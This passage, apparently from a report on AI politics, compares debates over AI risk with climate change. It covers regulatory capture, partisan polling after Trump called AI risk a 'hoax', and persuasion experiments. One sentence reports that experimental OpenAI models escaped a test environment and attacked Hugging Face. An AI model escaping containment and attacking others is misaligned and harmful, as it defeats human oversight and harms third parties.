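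On the third view, companies want rules because rules can keep out competitors. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) notes that regulatory capture is more likely when technology changes quickly and companies know more than their regulators. Compliance costs can also favour large companies. Safety testing that costs $10 million a year would take 0.1 percent of the revenue of a company that earns $10 billion, but half the revenue of one that earns $20 million. In 2025, David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering".

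Legislators can largely remove that advantage by exempting small companies, and California and New York aimed the main duties in their frontier AI laws at the largest developers. Those developers could still capture a regulator later if it came to depend on them for expertise. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cites this risk as a reason not to create a central AI regulator, and adds that capture need not involve corruption. But the charge of self-interest applies just as well to Leading the Future, whose donors have large investments in AI companies. A light national law that overrode stricter state laws would save those companies money.

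The three explanations can all be partly true. Executives may sincerely fear AI and still prefer the rules that burden them least, so the public can take their warnings seriously without trusting their proposals. Support for a rule is more convincing evidence of sincerity if it hurts the company in a way that it doesn't hurt its rivals. Anthropic's $40 million is a real cost, but it also supports rules that would bind its rivals. Giving METR access to internal data is somewhat better evidence, because the result embarrassed Anthropic and not its competitors.

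### How much of the parallel holds?

There is clear evidence that AI companies and their investors fund academic research, lobby against rules they dislike, spend heavily on elections and control evidence that outsiders need. There are also several documented cases of pressure on critics, although the companies dispute the reasons for some of them. It is plausible that the funding has distorted AI research and that calls for more evidence are meant to cause delay, but these are inferences from what other industries did. Nobody has yet shown either for AI with the kind of evidence that exists for tobacco.

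No public document shows an AI company privately concluding that its models could cause a catastrophe while telling the public they could not. At Exxon, that contrast between private knowledge and public denial was the most damaging part of the record. The leading AI developers have mostly admitted the danger in general terms, so a similar scandal would more likely concern specifics, such as a failed safety test that a company did not disclose. Lawsuits and whistleblowers exposed much of what the tobacco and oil companies knew, but often decades later. METR's access to Anthropic shows that an outside evaluator can uncover such information in months if the company grants access.

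## How did climate change become partisan, and is AI following?

Both sides of the fight over AI regulation still fund Republicans as well as Democrats, because neither party has settled on a position. American climate politics was once similarly unsettled. In 1988, the Republican presidential candidate George H. W. Bush promised to fight the greenhouse effect with "the White House effect". In March 2026, only 6 percent of Republicans told Gallup that they worried a great deal about global warming, the lowest share the polling firm has recorded.

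### How the American gap grew

Gallup has asked Americans about global warming since 1989. In 1997, about half of Democrats and about half of Republicans said its effects had already begun. By 2008, according to the sociologists Riley Dunlap and Aaron McCright, about three-quarters of Democrats said so, compared with about four in ten Republicans. Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.* puts the figures for March 2026 at 82 and 28 percent, a partisan gap of 54 points.

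Democrats and Republicans have moved in opposite directions on climate change. In 2001, 72 percent of Democrats and 52 percent of Republicans thought human activity was the main cause of warming. By 2026, the share had risen 18 points to 90 percent among Democrats and fallen 24 points to 28 percent among Republicans. Worry has recently changed much more among Democrats. The share of Democrats who worried a great deal averaged 49 percent between 2009 and 2016 and has averaged 69 percent since. The Republican average fell only from 15 to 11 percent, because few Republicans had been very worried to begin with.

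The parties' supporters disagree just as much about policy. In the decade that Pew has asked whether the federal government should do more about climate change, the gap between Democrats and Republicans has never been below 51 points, according to Insurance Journal's *Americans Doubt Countries Will Do Enough to Tame Climate Change* (2026). This year, 87 percent of Democrats and 31 percent of Republicans wanted the government to do more.

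Other surveys help date the start of the split. McCright and colleagues found that Democrats and Republicans moved apart on environmental spending mainly after 1992. In autumn 1997, the psychologist Jon Krosnick and colleagues interviewed Americans before and after the Clinton administration's campaign for the Kyoto treaty. National opinion hardly changed, but strong Democrats moved towards Clinton's position and strong Republicans did not. For another decade, some leading Republicans still wanted to cut emissions, including John McCain, the party's presidential candidate in 2008. In 2010 Bob Inglis, a Republican congressman from South Carolina who had proposed a carbon tax, lost his primary by a wide margin.

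Climate change became less partisan in Britain than in the United States. Margaret Thatcher, a Conservative prime minister and a trained chemist, warned the United Nations about greenhouse gases in 1989. Parliament passed the Climate Change Act of 2008 almost unanimously, and a Conservative government set the 2050 target for net zero emissions. Conservative voters have generally worried less about climate change than Labour voters, but the gap has been far smaller than the American one. Matthew Hornsey and colleagues compared 25 countries in 2018 and found that the link between conservative views and climate scepticism was stronger and more consistent in the United States than in any of the others, and that it was weak in most of them.

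So being conservative does not by itself make people doubt climate science. Britain may soon provide another test of whether voters follow their leaders on climate, because the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised in October 2025 to repeal the Climate Change Act. If they do, Britain's partisan gap on climate should now widen.

### Did voters follow their politicians?

Most voters have no time to read climate research, so they may rely on elite cues, which are signals from politicians or commentators they trust. Robert Brulle, Jason Carmichael and Craig Jenkins tested this idea in 2012. They combined 74 surveys into a quarterly measure of American concern about climate change from 2002 to 2010, then compared it with extreme weather, the supply of scientific information, media coverage, campaigning and the behaviour of politicians.

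Politicians' signals and the state of the economy had the largest effects on public concern about climate change. Media coverage also mattered, but it largely followed those two. Scientific information made little difference, and extreme weather made none. This is useful evidence against the information deficit model, though nine years of quarterly data provide only 36 data points, which is few for separating so many influences. The study also measured concern across the whole country, so it can't directly show why the parties moved apart.

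Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula examined decades of American news coverage of climate change and found that messages from Democrats were much more common than messages from Republican sceptics. Scepticism among Republican voters tended to grow after Democratic messages became more frequent. If Merkley and Stecula are right, many Republicans formed their views in reaction to Democrats. Al Gore, for example, may have persuaded Democrats to worry about the climate but made some Republicans less willing to, because he was a prominent Democrat.

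Both studies rely on the order of events, but voters can also influence politicians. Inglis's defeat showed other Republicans what their primary voters would punish. Fossil fuel companies also gave politicians reasons to express doubt, so a voter who followed a senator may have been following the industry indirectly.

### Do people reason to protect their identity?

Cues don't explain why people stick with their party's view when they meet good evidence against it. Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, proposed that they do this to protect their standing in a group. One person's opinion has no effect on the climate, but she may lose friends over it, so it makes sense for her to agree with the people around her. Kahan calls this identity-protective cognition. His theory implies that people who are good at reasoning will be better at finding arguments for their group's position, and therefore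 more divided.

In a 2012 survey of 1,540 Americans, Kahan and colleagues found that people who knew more science and were better with numbers were more polarised about climate risk. Kahan then designed an experiment to show the reasoning at work. Participants saw results from a fictional trial of a skin cream, in which 223 of the 298 patients who used the cream got better, as did 107 of the 128 who did not. The cream looks effective if you compare 223 with 107, but only 75 percent of the patients who used it got better, compared with 84 percent of those who did not, so patients did better without it.

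Other participants saw the same numbers presented as results from cities that had or had not banned carrying concealed handguns. Numerate people solved the skin cream problem more often than less numerate people. On the gun problem, their advantage was large when the right answer suited their politics and much smaller when it didn't.

That second finding has not held up well. In 2023, Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large, representative American sample. Some of the older results also have a simpler explanation. A conservative who has heard for years, from people she trusts, that climate models exaggerate will doubt a new study based on one. She may be weighing it against what she already believes, as anyone would, without caring what her friends think. Well-informed partisans do disagree more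 about the climate, but Kahan's explanation for this is much less secure than it seemed a decade ago.

### Disliking the remedy

Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay suggested in 2014 that people sometimes doubt a problem because they dislike the proposed solution, a tendency they called solution aversion. Their participants read that temperatures would rise by 3.2°F this century, along with a proposed policy response. When the policy was a carbon tax or other regulation, 22 percent of Republicans accepted that temperatures would rise at least that much. When it relied on the free market and new technology, 55 percent did. Democrats' answers hardly changed. In another experiment, liberals played down the danger of violent burglaries when the suggested remedy was looser gun laws.

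Solution aversion fits the timing of the American split, because Republicans began to move away in the 1990s, when governments turned from studying the climate to negotiating limits on emissions. It fits Britain less well, since many Conservatives voted for the Climate Change Act despite disliking regulation. Experiments that record people's answers minutes after they read a short text also show little about how people form beliefs over 20 years.

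Elite cues explain the widest range of this evidence, including the difference between the two countries. Dislike of the remedies probably helps explain why American conservative leaders sent sceptical cues.

### AI before September 2026

In June 2025, 50 percent of Republicans and 51 percent of Democrats said they were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* noted that the parties still differed over regulation.

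The figures were equal in 2025 because the parties' views were moving in opposite directions. Republicans had been the more concerned party since 2021, but their share had fallen by 9 points since 2023 while the Democratic share rose. In other surveys that year, Democrats were already slightly more concerned. In *Americans are more concerned about the environmental impacts of AI*, from EPIC, an energy institute at the University of Chicago, 38 percent of Democrats and 32 percent of Republicans expected AI to do more harm than good to the economy. For the environment, the figures were 37 and 28 percent.

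The drift continued into February 2026, when YouGov (2026) found that Republicans were more likely than Democrats to trust AI. But in a May poll, Politico's *Poll: Job losses, China threats split GOP on Trump’s AI agenda* (2026), only 13 percent of Trump's 2024 voters wanted the federal government to stay out of regulating AI. About three in four wanted either strict rules or broad principles for companies to work out.

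Few voters had given the subject much weight. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported a survey of 3,008 registered voters from around the start of June. Of these, 27 percent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 percent named AI as one of their two most important issues. People are more likely to follow a party on a subject they have thought little about, so a strong cue from a party could have had a large effect.

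### The "hoax" posts

The cue came on 14 September 2026, just after Amodei, Altman and Musk had called for a slowdown. Two months earlier, experimental OpenAI models had escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code.

Trump answered in a series of posts on his social network that AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity" was "a HOAX", according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). He added that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them. The news agency AFP quoted him calling the AI warnings "even wilder" than the investigation of his links to Russia "or the Global Warming Scam".

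This was a very clear elite cue, because Trump told his supporters what to think about AI risk and grouped it with things they already rejected. He also tied the warnings to limits on AI, a remedy many of them dislike, by arguing that such limits would let China overtake the United States.

### What the polls found

*Trump and AI* (2026) reports a two-day online survey of 1,007 likely voters, which an unnamed pollster began the day after the posts. Among Republicans, 77 percent approved of Trump's performance as president, but only 40 percent approved of his handling of AI, and 42 percent were unsure. When asked whether they cared more about safety or innovation in AI, 73 percent of Republicans and 80 percent of Democrats chose safety.

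The London firm Public First polled 2,064 adults for Politico between 13 and 15 September, so some of them answered before Trump had posted anything. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 70 percent of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 60 percent of Trump's voters saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that about equal shares of the two groups thought this "almost certain". They differed more on whether to pause development, which 58 percent of Harris voters and 44 percent of Trump voters favoured.

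AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago, surveyed 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September. According to Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. Yet about eight in ten adults, with similar shares in both parties, thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. The parties disagreed about other goals, with Republicans putting more weight on the economy and competition with China, and Democrats on the environment, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026).

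Two further polls found that support for rules was still broad. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, most voters wanted new regulations and thought that neither Trump's administration nor Congress took the risks seriously enough, as Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) reported on 7 October. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 86 percent of adults supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. If Republicans were 30 percent of that sample and made up all of the 14 percent who did not support the idea, more than half of Republicans would still have supported it.

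### Cue, drift or wording?

The table compares these results with two polls from July 2026. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) asked whether AI was risky for society, and YouGov asked whether AI was advancing too quickly. The table also includes a late September poll, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

| Poll | View | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
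|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, June 2025 | More concerned than excited | 51% | 50% | 1 |
| Wisconsin, July 2026 | AI is at least somewhat risky for society | 85% | 84% | 1 |
| YouGov, 25–27 July | AI is advancing too quickly | 68% | 56% | 12 |
| Politico, 13–15 September | At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 70% (Harris voters) | 60% (Trump voters) | 10 |
| *Trump and AI*, 15–16 September | Safety matters more than innovation | 80% | 73% | 7 |
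| YouGov, 18–21 September | AI's risks are very serious | 53% | 29% | 24 |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | AI is developing too fast | 76% | 54% | 22 |

Much of the apparent growth in the partisan gap between the first row and the last, 15 months later, comes from question wording. The gap differs by 11 points between the two July polls, both taken before Trump posted. Almost everyone agrees that AI carries some risk, so a question about that leaves little room for a gap, while questions about speed, or about whether the risks are "very" serious, leave much more.

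YouGov's July question and AP-NORC's September question are close enough to compare, though the pollsters used different methods. The gap between the parties grew from 12 to 22 points, mostly because Democrats rose from 68 to 76 percent, while Republicans barely moved, from 56 to 54. If Trump's posts had made Republicans dismiss the danger, the Republican figure should have fallen further. Democrats may have reacted against Trump, as Merkley and Stecula think Republicans once reacted against Gore, or they may have taken the executives' warnings more seriously.

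The change may also be partly noise. AP-NORC's margin of error is 2.9 points for the whole sample. If each party made up about 40 percent of the sample, the margin would be about 4.6 points for each party and 6.5 for the gap between them. YouGov's figures add their own error. A ten-point increase in the gap is therefore suggestive but not conclusive.

The best evidence for a cue comes from *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) by Navigator Research, a progressive polling project that repeatedly asks whether people view AI favourably. Among Republicans, favourable views exceeded unfavourable ones by 17 points in December 2025, trailed by 1 point in September 2026, and led again by 15 points in the survey of 1–5 October. An effective cue would produce roughly this pattern. But Navigator dates the middle survey only to September, so it may have come before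 or after the posts. Americans as a whole also became more favourable, by 10 points, which suggests that the shock of the executives' warnings was wearing off. And Republicans only returned to about their December level.

Republicans have also heard conflicting views on AI regulation from their own politicians. In 2025 Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill to have the federal government test the most advanced AI systems. That December Ron DeSantis, the governor of Florida, proposed AI rules for his state although Trump wanted a single national approach. Some Democrats have resisted regulation. Gavin Newsom, California's governor, vetoed the 2024 bill on catastrophic harm and signed a milder one a year later, and Governor Jared Polis of Colorado pressed legislators to delay and weaken his state's AI law. By contrast, Republicans who wanted climate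 regulation had become rare by the early 2010s.

Voters do not yet see AI as either party's issue. In the AP-NORC poll, 23 percent trusted the Democrats more to handle it, 21 percent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 percent trusted neither. Navigator found that 44 percent trusted neither party or were unsure on AI, compared with 20 percent on immigration.

A slow drift that began by 2023 therefore explains the existing gap better than the posts do. Differences in question wording also make the gap appear to have grown more than it has. The posts may still have an effect, since these polls cover only three weeks and Republicans took many years to move away from climate science.

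Pew could largely settle the question by asking again, as it has since 2021, whether people are more concerned than excited about AI. If Republican concern had kept falling at its 2023 to 2025 pace, it would have reached about 44 percent by autumn 2026. A figure near that would point to drift, and a much lower one to something new. Even a sharp fall wouldn't prove that Trump caused it. For that, researchers would have to show his posts to randomly chosen Republicans and compare their answers with those of Republicans who hadn't seen them.

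## Which messages change minds, and for how long?

A randomised test of Trump's posts would be a message experiment. Psychologists have run many message experiments on climate change but only a few on AI.

### How to read a message experiment

Researchers randomly assign people to groups that read different messages, or to a control group that reads nothing or something irrelevant, and then ask everyone the same questions. If the groups are large, random assignment should make them alike in age, politics and everything else, so a difference in their average answers probably comes from the message.

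Researchers often report this difference in points on the scale they used. To compare experiments with different scales, they divide it by the standard deviation, which measures how widely people's answers vary:

d = (average among readers − average in the control group) / standard deviation

Suppose answers on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 25 points. A message that raises the average by 2 points then has an effect of 0.08 standard deviations. An average person would go from scoring higher than 50 percent of the control group to scoring higher than 53 percent.

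Climate messages in the United States also had an average effect of 0.08 in *Influencing climate change attitudes in the United States* (Rode, Dent and colleagues, 2021), which combined 396 results from 76 experiments with about 76,000 participants. The paper found no clear difference between types of message, or between Democrats and Republicans. Messages had less effect on support for policies than on belief in climate change. Climate Advocacy Lab, a resource for campaigners, therefore advises them to measure policy support directly rather than assume it will follow belief.

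But the 76 experiments used different questions and different participants, which could hide real differences between messages. Researchers have since begun to run megastudies, which test many messages at once on the same questions.

### Eleven messages in 63 countries

*Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) is the largest climate megastudy. It tested 11 messages, chosen from other researchers' proposals, on 59,440 people in 63 countries. The control group read a passage from a literary text. Everyone then answered questions about their beliefs, the policies they supported and whether they would share a fact about food and carbon emissions on social media.

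Finally, participants could do a dull task to fund real trees. They searched lists of numbers for those with an even first digit and an odd second digit, and the researchers paid for one tree per completed page, up to eight.

| Outcome | Most effective message | Change compared with the control group |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in climate change (0–100) | Making climate change feel closer | +2.3 points |
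| Support for climate policies (0–100) | Writing a letter to a child to read in the future | +2.6 points |
| Willingness to share the fact | "Doom and gloom" about the consequences | +12.1 percentage points |
| Trees planted | None | No gain, and several messages reduced planting |

A different message performed best on each of the first three outcomes, so a campaigner has to decide which outcome matters most before choosing a message. The 12-point gain in sharing may overstate the effect, because agreeing to share a fact takes no effort and the researchers did not check whether anyone posted it.

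The fall in tree planting is hard to interpret because the messages that reduced it also took the longest to complete, so participants may have run out of patience. When the researchers adjusted for time, in an analysis they had not planned in advance, five of the other messages appeared to increase planting. About half of all participants also finished all eight pages, so they could not have planted more.

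Most participants already believed in climate change; the average belief score was about 86 out of 100. Messages that raised policy support mostly worked on people who already believed at least moderately. Only the letter worked at almost every level of belief. The researchers excluded about 29 percent of those who finished the survey, mainly for failing attention checks. Excluding them made the comparison cleaner, but a real campaign also has to reach inattentive people.

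### Newer tests in the United States

Two American megastudies appeared in January 2026. One, *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* (Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2026), tested the 10 most-cited messaging strategies on 13,544 Americans. Six of the messages changed several attitudes, by 1 to 4 percentage points, but none increased donations to environmental groups. The effects varied little between parties, which is evidence against the common advice to write separate messages for conservatives. Robb Willer, one of the researchers, told the Stanford Woods Institute for the Environment that advocates should be "realistic about the modest effects" of a single short message.

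*A megastudy of behavioral interventions* (Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues, 2026) found more encouraging results. It tested 17 messages on 31,324 Americans and measured advocacy more than belief. The most consistently effective message described campaigns that had succeeded, told people that taking part would make them happier, and asked them to write about such experiences. It raised a combined measure of public advocacy, which included joining mailing lists and promising to attend marches, by 10 percentage points, and a measure of political advocacy by 6 points.

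Many of these outcomes were promises, but the researchers also delivered real letters to politicians and made real donations. In the control group, 41 percent wrote to their representative. A message that presented protecting the environment as patriotic raised the odds of writing by 27 percent, bringing the share to about 47 percent. A message about keeping America's natural places pure and sacred increased donations and was one of the few that worked on Republicans.

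The two megastudies therefore disagree about donations. Goldwert and her colleagues' exercises often asked people to write about their own views, which may have engaged them more than the short texts in the other study. Nobody has tested whether this explains the difference.

A third comparison casts doubt on a very popular kind of message, which tells people how changing their lifestyle would reduce their carbon footprint, the idea that BP had promoted. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* (Sinclair, Cosme and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 strategies, including this one, on 7,624 Americans. Participants who received this message came to think that such changes mattered more, but they did not intend to make more of them. Like the research that Moser and Dilling reviewed, this suggests that a lack of information is often not what stops people from acting.

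Megastudies mostly use texts written for the experiment. *Divergence between predicted and actual perception of climate information* reports an experiment in which 935 climate sceptics each read a newspaper article, chosen at random from 60 about climate change and two on other topics. The climate articles had an overall effect of 0.07 standard deviations, close to the average that Rode and colleagues had found. Nearly all of this came from a shift of 0.23 standard deviations in how urgent readers thought climate change was. Ordinary journalism can therefore persuade sceptics a little, at least when they are paid to read it.

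### Does it help to talk about something else?

In 2016, Thomas Bernauer and Liam McGrath found that giving people reasons to cut emissions such as new technology and jobs, stronger communities or better health did not reliably win more support than the usual reason, avoiding dangerous climate change. This is evidence against the view, held by some communicators, that they can win more support by talking about jobs or health than about the climate.

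Other researchers have reported better results for health messages. *Communicating the health implications of global environmental change*, a review of experiments, reports that health messages raised support for climate policy in four of five studies that compared them with no message or an unrelated one. Those comparisons don't show whether health messages work better than ordinary climate messages. The review also describes a study in which 7,500 adults saw pairs of messages and chose the one that made them more supportive. Messages about health did best, but people may be poor judges of what would change their minds, which is also a weakness of the ranking of AI messages by Trippenbach and colleagues.

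Replacing "climate" with "health", or "extinction" with "jobs", is therefore unlikely to change many minds. A health or jobs message may still be useful if it introduces a different policy or reaches people who would ignore the original, but these experiments mostly did not test either possibility.

### The 97 percent message

The most studied climate message is that 97 percent of climate scientists agree that humans are warming the planet. The best-known source of the figure is a 2013 study by John Cook and colleagues, who rated the summaries of 11,944 scientific papers. About 66 percent took no position on the cause of warming, 32.6 percent endorsed a human cause, 0.7 percent rejected it and 0.3 percent were uncertain. Excluding the summaries that took no position, 97 percent (32.6 / 33.6) endorsed a human cause.

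Two-thirds of the papers took no position on what causes global warming, and critics object that the 97 percent figure excludes them. But a scientist writing about ocean currents has little reason to restate the cause, just as a biologist rarely states that she accepts evolution. Cook's team also asked authors to rate their own papers in full, and again about 97 percent of the papers that took a position endorsed the human cause. Later counts have gone as high as 99.9 percent.

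The case for publicising the figure rests on the "gateway belief model" of Sander van der Linden and colleagues. In this model, learning how much scientists agree makes people more certain that climate change is real and caused by humans, and more worried about it. That certainty and worry then lead them to support action.

The broadest test is *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024), by Bojana Većkalov and colleagues. They recruited 10,527 people, who on average underestimated the scientists' agreement by 12 percentage points. Reading the 97 percent message had these effects:

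| Outcome | Effect (d) |
|---|---|
| Perceived agreement among scientists | 0.47 |
| Belief that climate change is real and caused by humans | 0.06 to 0.10 |
| Worry about climate change | 0.05 |
| Support for public action | No direct effect found |

In these results, as in the gateway model, the effect starts with perceived agreement, but it shrinks at every step. Any effect on policy support is therefore very hard to detect. If each unit of extra worry produced half a unit of extra support, an increase of 0.05 in worry would raise support by only 0.025. By a common rule of thumb, an experiment needs about 16/d² people per group to have a good chance of detecting an effect of size d. For an effect of 0.025, that is more than 25,000 people per group, but Većkalov's team had about 3,500.

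The result therefore doesn't refute the gateway model. But if the message affects policy support only in the way the model describes, the effect is too small for a campaign to rely on. A second version of the message, which added that 88 percent of climate experts consider climate change a crisis, worked no better.

One big advantage of the consensus message is that it doesn't seem to polarise people. In the 27-country test, it corrected misperceptions more among right-leaning people and those with little trust in climate scientists, partly because they had underestimated the agreement more. About two-thirds of the participants had a university degree, so they were not typical of their countries, but American results are consistent with this finding. *How to Talk About Climate Change Across Political Divides* (Reinhart and Pobis, 2026) reports that consensus messages did more than the others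 in Voelkel's megastudy to convince people that the world had warmed, although by only a few percentage points.

People who warn of an AI catastrophe can't copy this message, because AI researchers disagree widely about how likely one is. They can accurately say that many experts take the risk seriously, but nobody has shown that this weaker statement has the same effect.

### Does fear work?

Many climate communicators believe that frightening people makes them give up. They often cite a 2009 paper by Saffron O'Neill and Sophie Nicholson-Cole, *"Fear Won't Do It"*, which drew on discussions and image-sorting exercises with small groups in Britain. Dramatic pictures of climate damage made participants think the issue was important but feel less able to do anything about it. Pictures of ordinary measures, such as insulating a house, made them feel more capable.

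Fear failed in another way in two small experiments that Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer reported in 2011. People read articles about global warming that ended with either terrible consequences or possible solutions. The terrible endings made those who believed strongly that the world is fair more sceptical, perhaps because innocent children suffering for other people's emissions would contradict that belief.

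Frightening messages have a much better record outside climate research. In 2015, Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined the results of 127 papers, with about 27,000 participants, and found that such messages changed attitudes, intentions and behaviour by an average of 0.29 standard deviations. The messages worked better when they also told people how to protect themselves. The researchers found no circumstances in which fear reliably backfired.

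These results are easier to reconcile than they seem, because most of the papers in Tannenbaum's analysis were about health, where a frightened person can often do something about the threat. A smoker who fears lung cancer can stop smoking and get most of the benefit herself. Someone who fears climate change can't stop it alone, so the fear may not lead to anything she considers worth doing.

In the megastudies, a message's effect also depended on the audience and the outcome measured. The frightening message in the 63-country study increased willingness to share information, even among people who doubted climate change, but it lowered support for climate policy among people whose belief was weak or moderate. A campaigner who counted only shares would have judged the message a success and missed the drop in policy support.

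Fear raised people's intentions to act in an experiment by Sinclair and colleagues. The most effective strategy had participants imagine living through a bad future that people could still prevent, which increased their fear and anger. The versions about a good future did not clearly change intentions. In a study by Goldwert and colleagues, however, a message that combined threats with possible solutions had less effect than one about successful campaigns and happiness. These experiments compared whole exercises, so it is hard to separate the effect of emotion from the effects of other differences between the exercises.

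Frightening messages therefore sometimes work, but making them more frightening is not enough. A message about AI catastrophe that names no remedy resembles the climate messages that left people feeling helpless. A more promising message would name something readers can do, such as asking their representative to vote for a particular testing law, and give them some reason to think it could help. Researchers have not yet compared the two kinds of message directly.

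### How quickly the effect fades

In most of these experiments, researchers questioned participants within minutes of showing them a message. Brendan Nyhan, Ethan Porter and Thomas Wood followed people for longer in a study published in 2022. They surveyed Americans in four rounds and randomly varied what they read about climate change. About 2,900 people completed the last round. Articles about the science immediately made people's beliefs more accurate, including among Republicans and people who had rejected human-caused warming.

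But the gains had largely faded by later rounds. Sceptical opinion articles could also cancel them, whereas news stories about the parties' disagreement over the climate did not. Scientists therefore had to keep repeating the evidence, and their opponents could offset it so long as they kept answering. This helps explain how companies could benefit from paying to spread doubt even if no single advertisement had a lasting effect.

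A small effect can disappear quickly. If a message raises support by 3 points and the effect halves every two weeks, less than half a point will remain after six weeks. According to Reinhart and Pobis, Jan Voelkel compared short messages to a session of physical therapy because they show what would have to change but do not cure the problem. The comparison is imperfect because physical therapists know that repeated sessions help, while few message experiments have tested whether a tenth message adds anything to the first nine.

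### Warning people about misleading tactics

Communicators can also try to protect people before they meet a misleading claim, by warning them that someone may try to mislead them and showing them how the trick works. Psychologists call this "prebunking", or inoculation, after the way a vaccine exposes the body to a weakened virus.

Van der Linden's 2017 experiment, in which a petition of supposed experts cancelled out the 97 percent message, also tested this method. Before seeing the petition, some participants read a general warning that politically motivated groups try to make scientists seem divided. These participants kept about a third of the effect of the 97 percent message. Others read the same warning and also learned that the petition's signatures included Charles Darwin and members of the Spice Girls, and that fewer than 1 percent of the signatories had any background in climate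 science. This second group kept about two-thirds of the effect.

ScienceUpFirst, a Canadian campaign against misinformation, reports that the most successful message in Voelkel's megastudy also combined the scientific consensus with a warning about fake debates. This fits the 2017 result, although the megastudy did not separate the effect of the warning from that of the consensus.

In 2023 Tobia Spampatti and colleagues ran a harder test of prebunking. They gave about 6,800 people in 12 countries one of six protective messages, on subjects such as scientific consensus or trust in scientists, and then showed them a series of real misleading statements about the climate. The statements weakened belief in climate change, and the protective messages hardly helped. Van der Linden had warned people about the exact petition they would see, whereas Spampatti's team used broader messages against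 many claims. Prebunking probably works best when communicators know which claim people will see, but they often don't know this in advance.

Teaching people to spot misinformation can also make them too suspicious. In 2023 Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham reanalysed experiments on games that teach this skill, and found that the games mostly made players more likely to call any headline false, including true ones. This would be a serious problem for AI, because each side accuses the other of manipulation. People warned that AI companies exaggerate danger to win favourable rules may dismiss a real danger, and people warned that companies hide danger may dismiss accurate good news.

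### Experiments on warnings about AI

Researchers have run far fewer experiments on AI messages. In Hoes and Gilardi's study, extinction headlines slightly raised people's ratings of existential risk. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether describing AI in human terms changes how people see it. Many critics think that saying a model "thinks" or "decides" leads readers to overestimate it.

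Between January and May 2026, researchers recruited Americans online and gave them seven or eight pages of articles about either language models or the systems that recommend films and products. Each text had two versions, one that described the systems in human terms and one that didn't. On almost all the questions, the wording made little or no difference to how people's views changed.

A fifth group read a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three articles on catastrophic risk, one of which compared AI to nuclear weapons. Its 97 readers came to see AI's effect on society less positively and had less confidence in safety testing. The Bayes factor for the first result was about 147,000, meaning the answers were that many times more probable if the packet had changed people's views than if it had not. This is very strong evidence of a change, but it doesn't show how large the change was.

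The result for safety testing is less certain. To avoid repetition, participants answered different questions on this subject before and after reading, and everyone received them in the same order, so some of the change could come from the questions. The analysis also compared the Doomsday readers' answers only with their own earlier ones, not with those of another group. The evidence was inconclusive on whether readers became more worried about humans losing control of AI, one of the main fears in such articles. The researchers had included the packet mainly to check that their method could detect a change at all, which it did.

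*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) studied the audience at a Harvard talk in March 2026. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him and raised objections. Before and after the event, the audience estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power if companies developed it largely unimpeded.

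Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the event, the median estimate rose from about 50 percent to about 70 percent. People chose from broad bands such as 40 to 60 percent, so the median could move only in large jumps. The mean rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Of the 89, 33 percent raised their estimate, 7 percent lowered it, and the rest did not change. Newcomers moved most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. No one among the 10 self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it.

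This was not a randomised experiment. The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and 93 percent already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70 percent of American voters in a 2023 poll. About half of the 180 people present did not complete both surveys. Some may have given higher answers because they thought the speaker wanted them. The speaker was also one of the paper's two authors. The event shows that a long argument can shift the views of interested newcomers on the evening they hear it, but not how it would affect people who would not have chosen to attend.

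AI can also help write messages. Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The As-If Machine*, described a system that helps people write a story about how a policy problem would affect them. They ran randomised tests on cuts to science funding and cyberattacks on satellites, not on risks from AI. Compared with a story by an expert, writing with the system made the two problems feel closer to people's lives, by 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations respectively. The effect on attitudes to policy was smaller for science funding, at 0.16 standard deviations, and larger for satellites, at 0.54.

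The researchers suggest that the results differed because the satellite problem was less politically divisive. They had also switched to more sensitive questions for that experiment, which may explain part of the difference. Either way, making a danger feel close did not guarantee support for a policy, as climate communicators had already found.

### Lasting effects and votes

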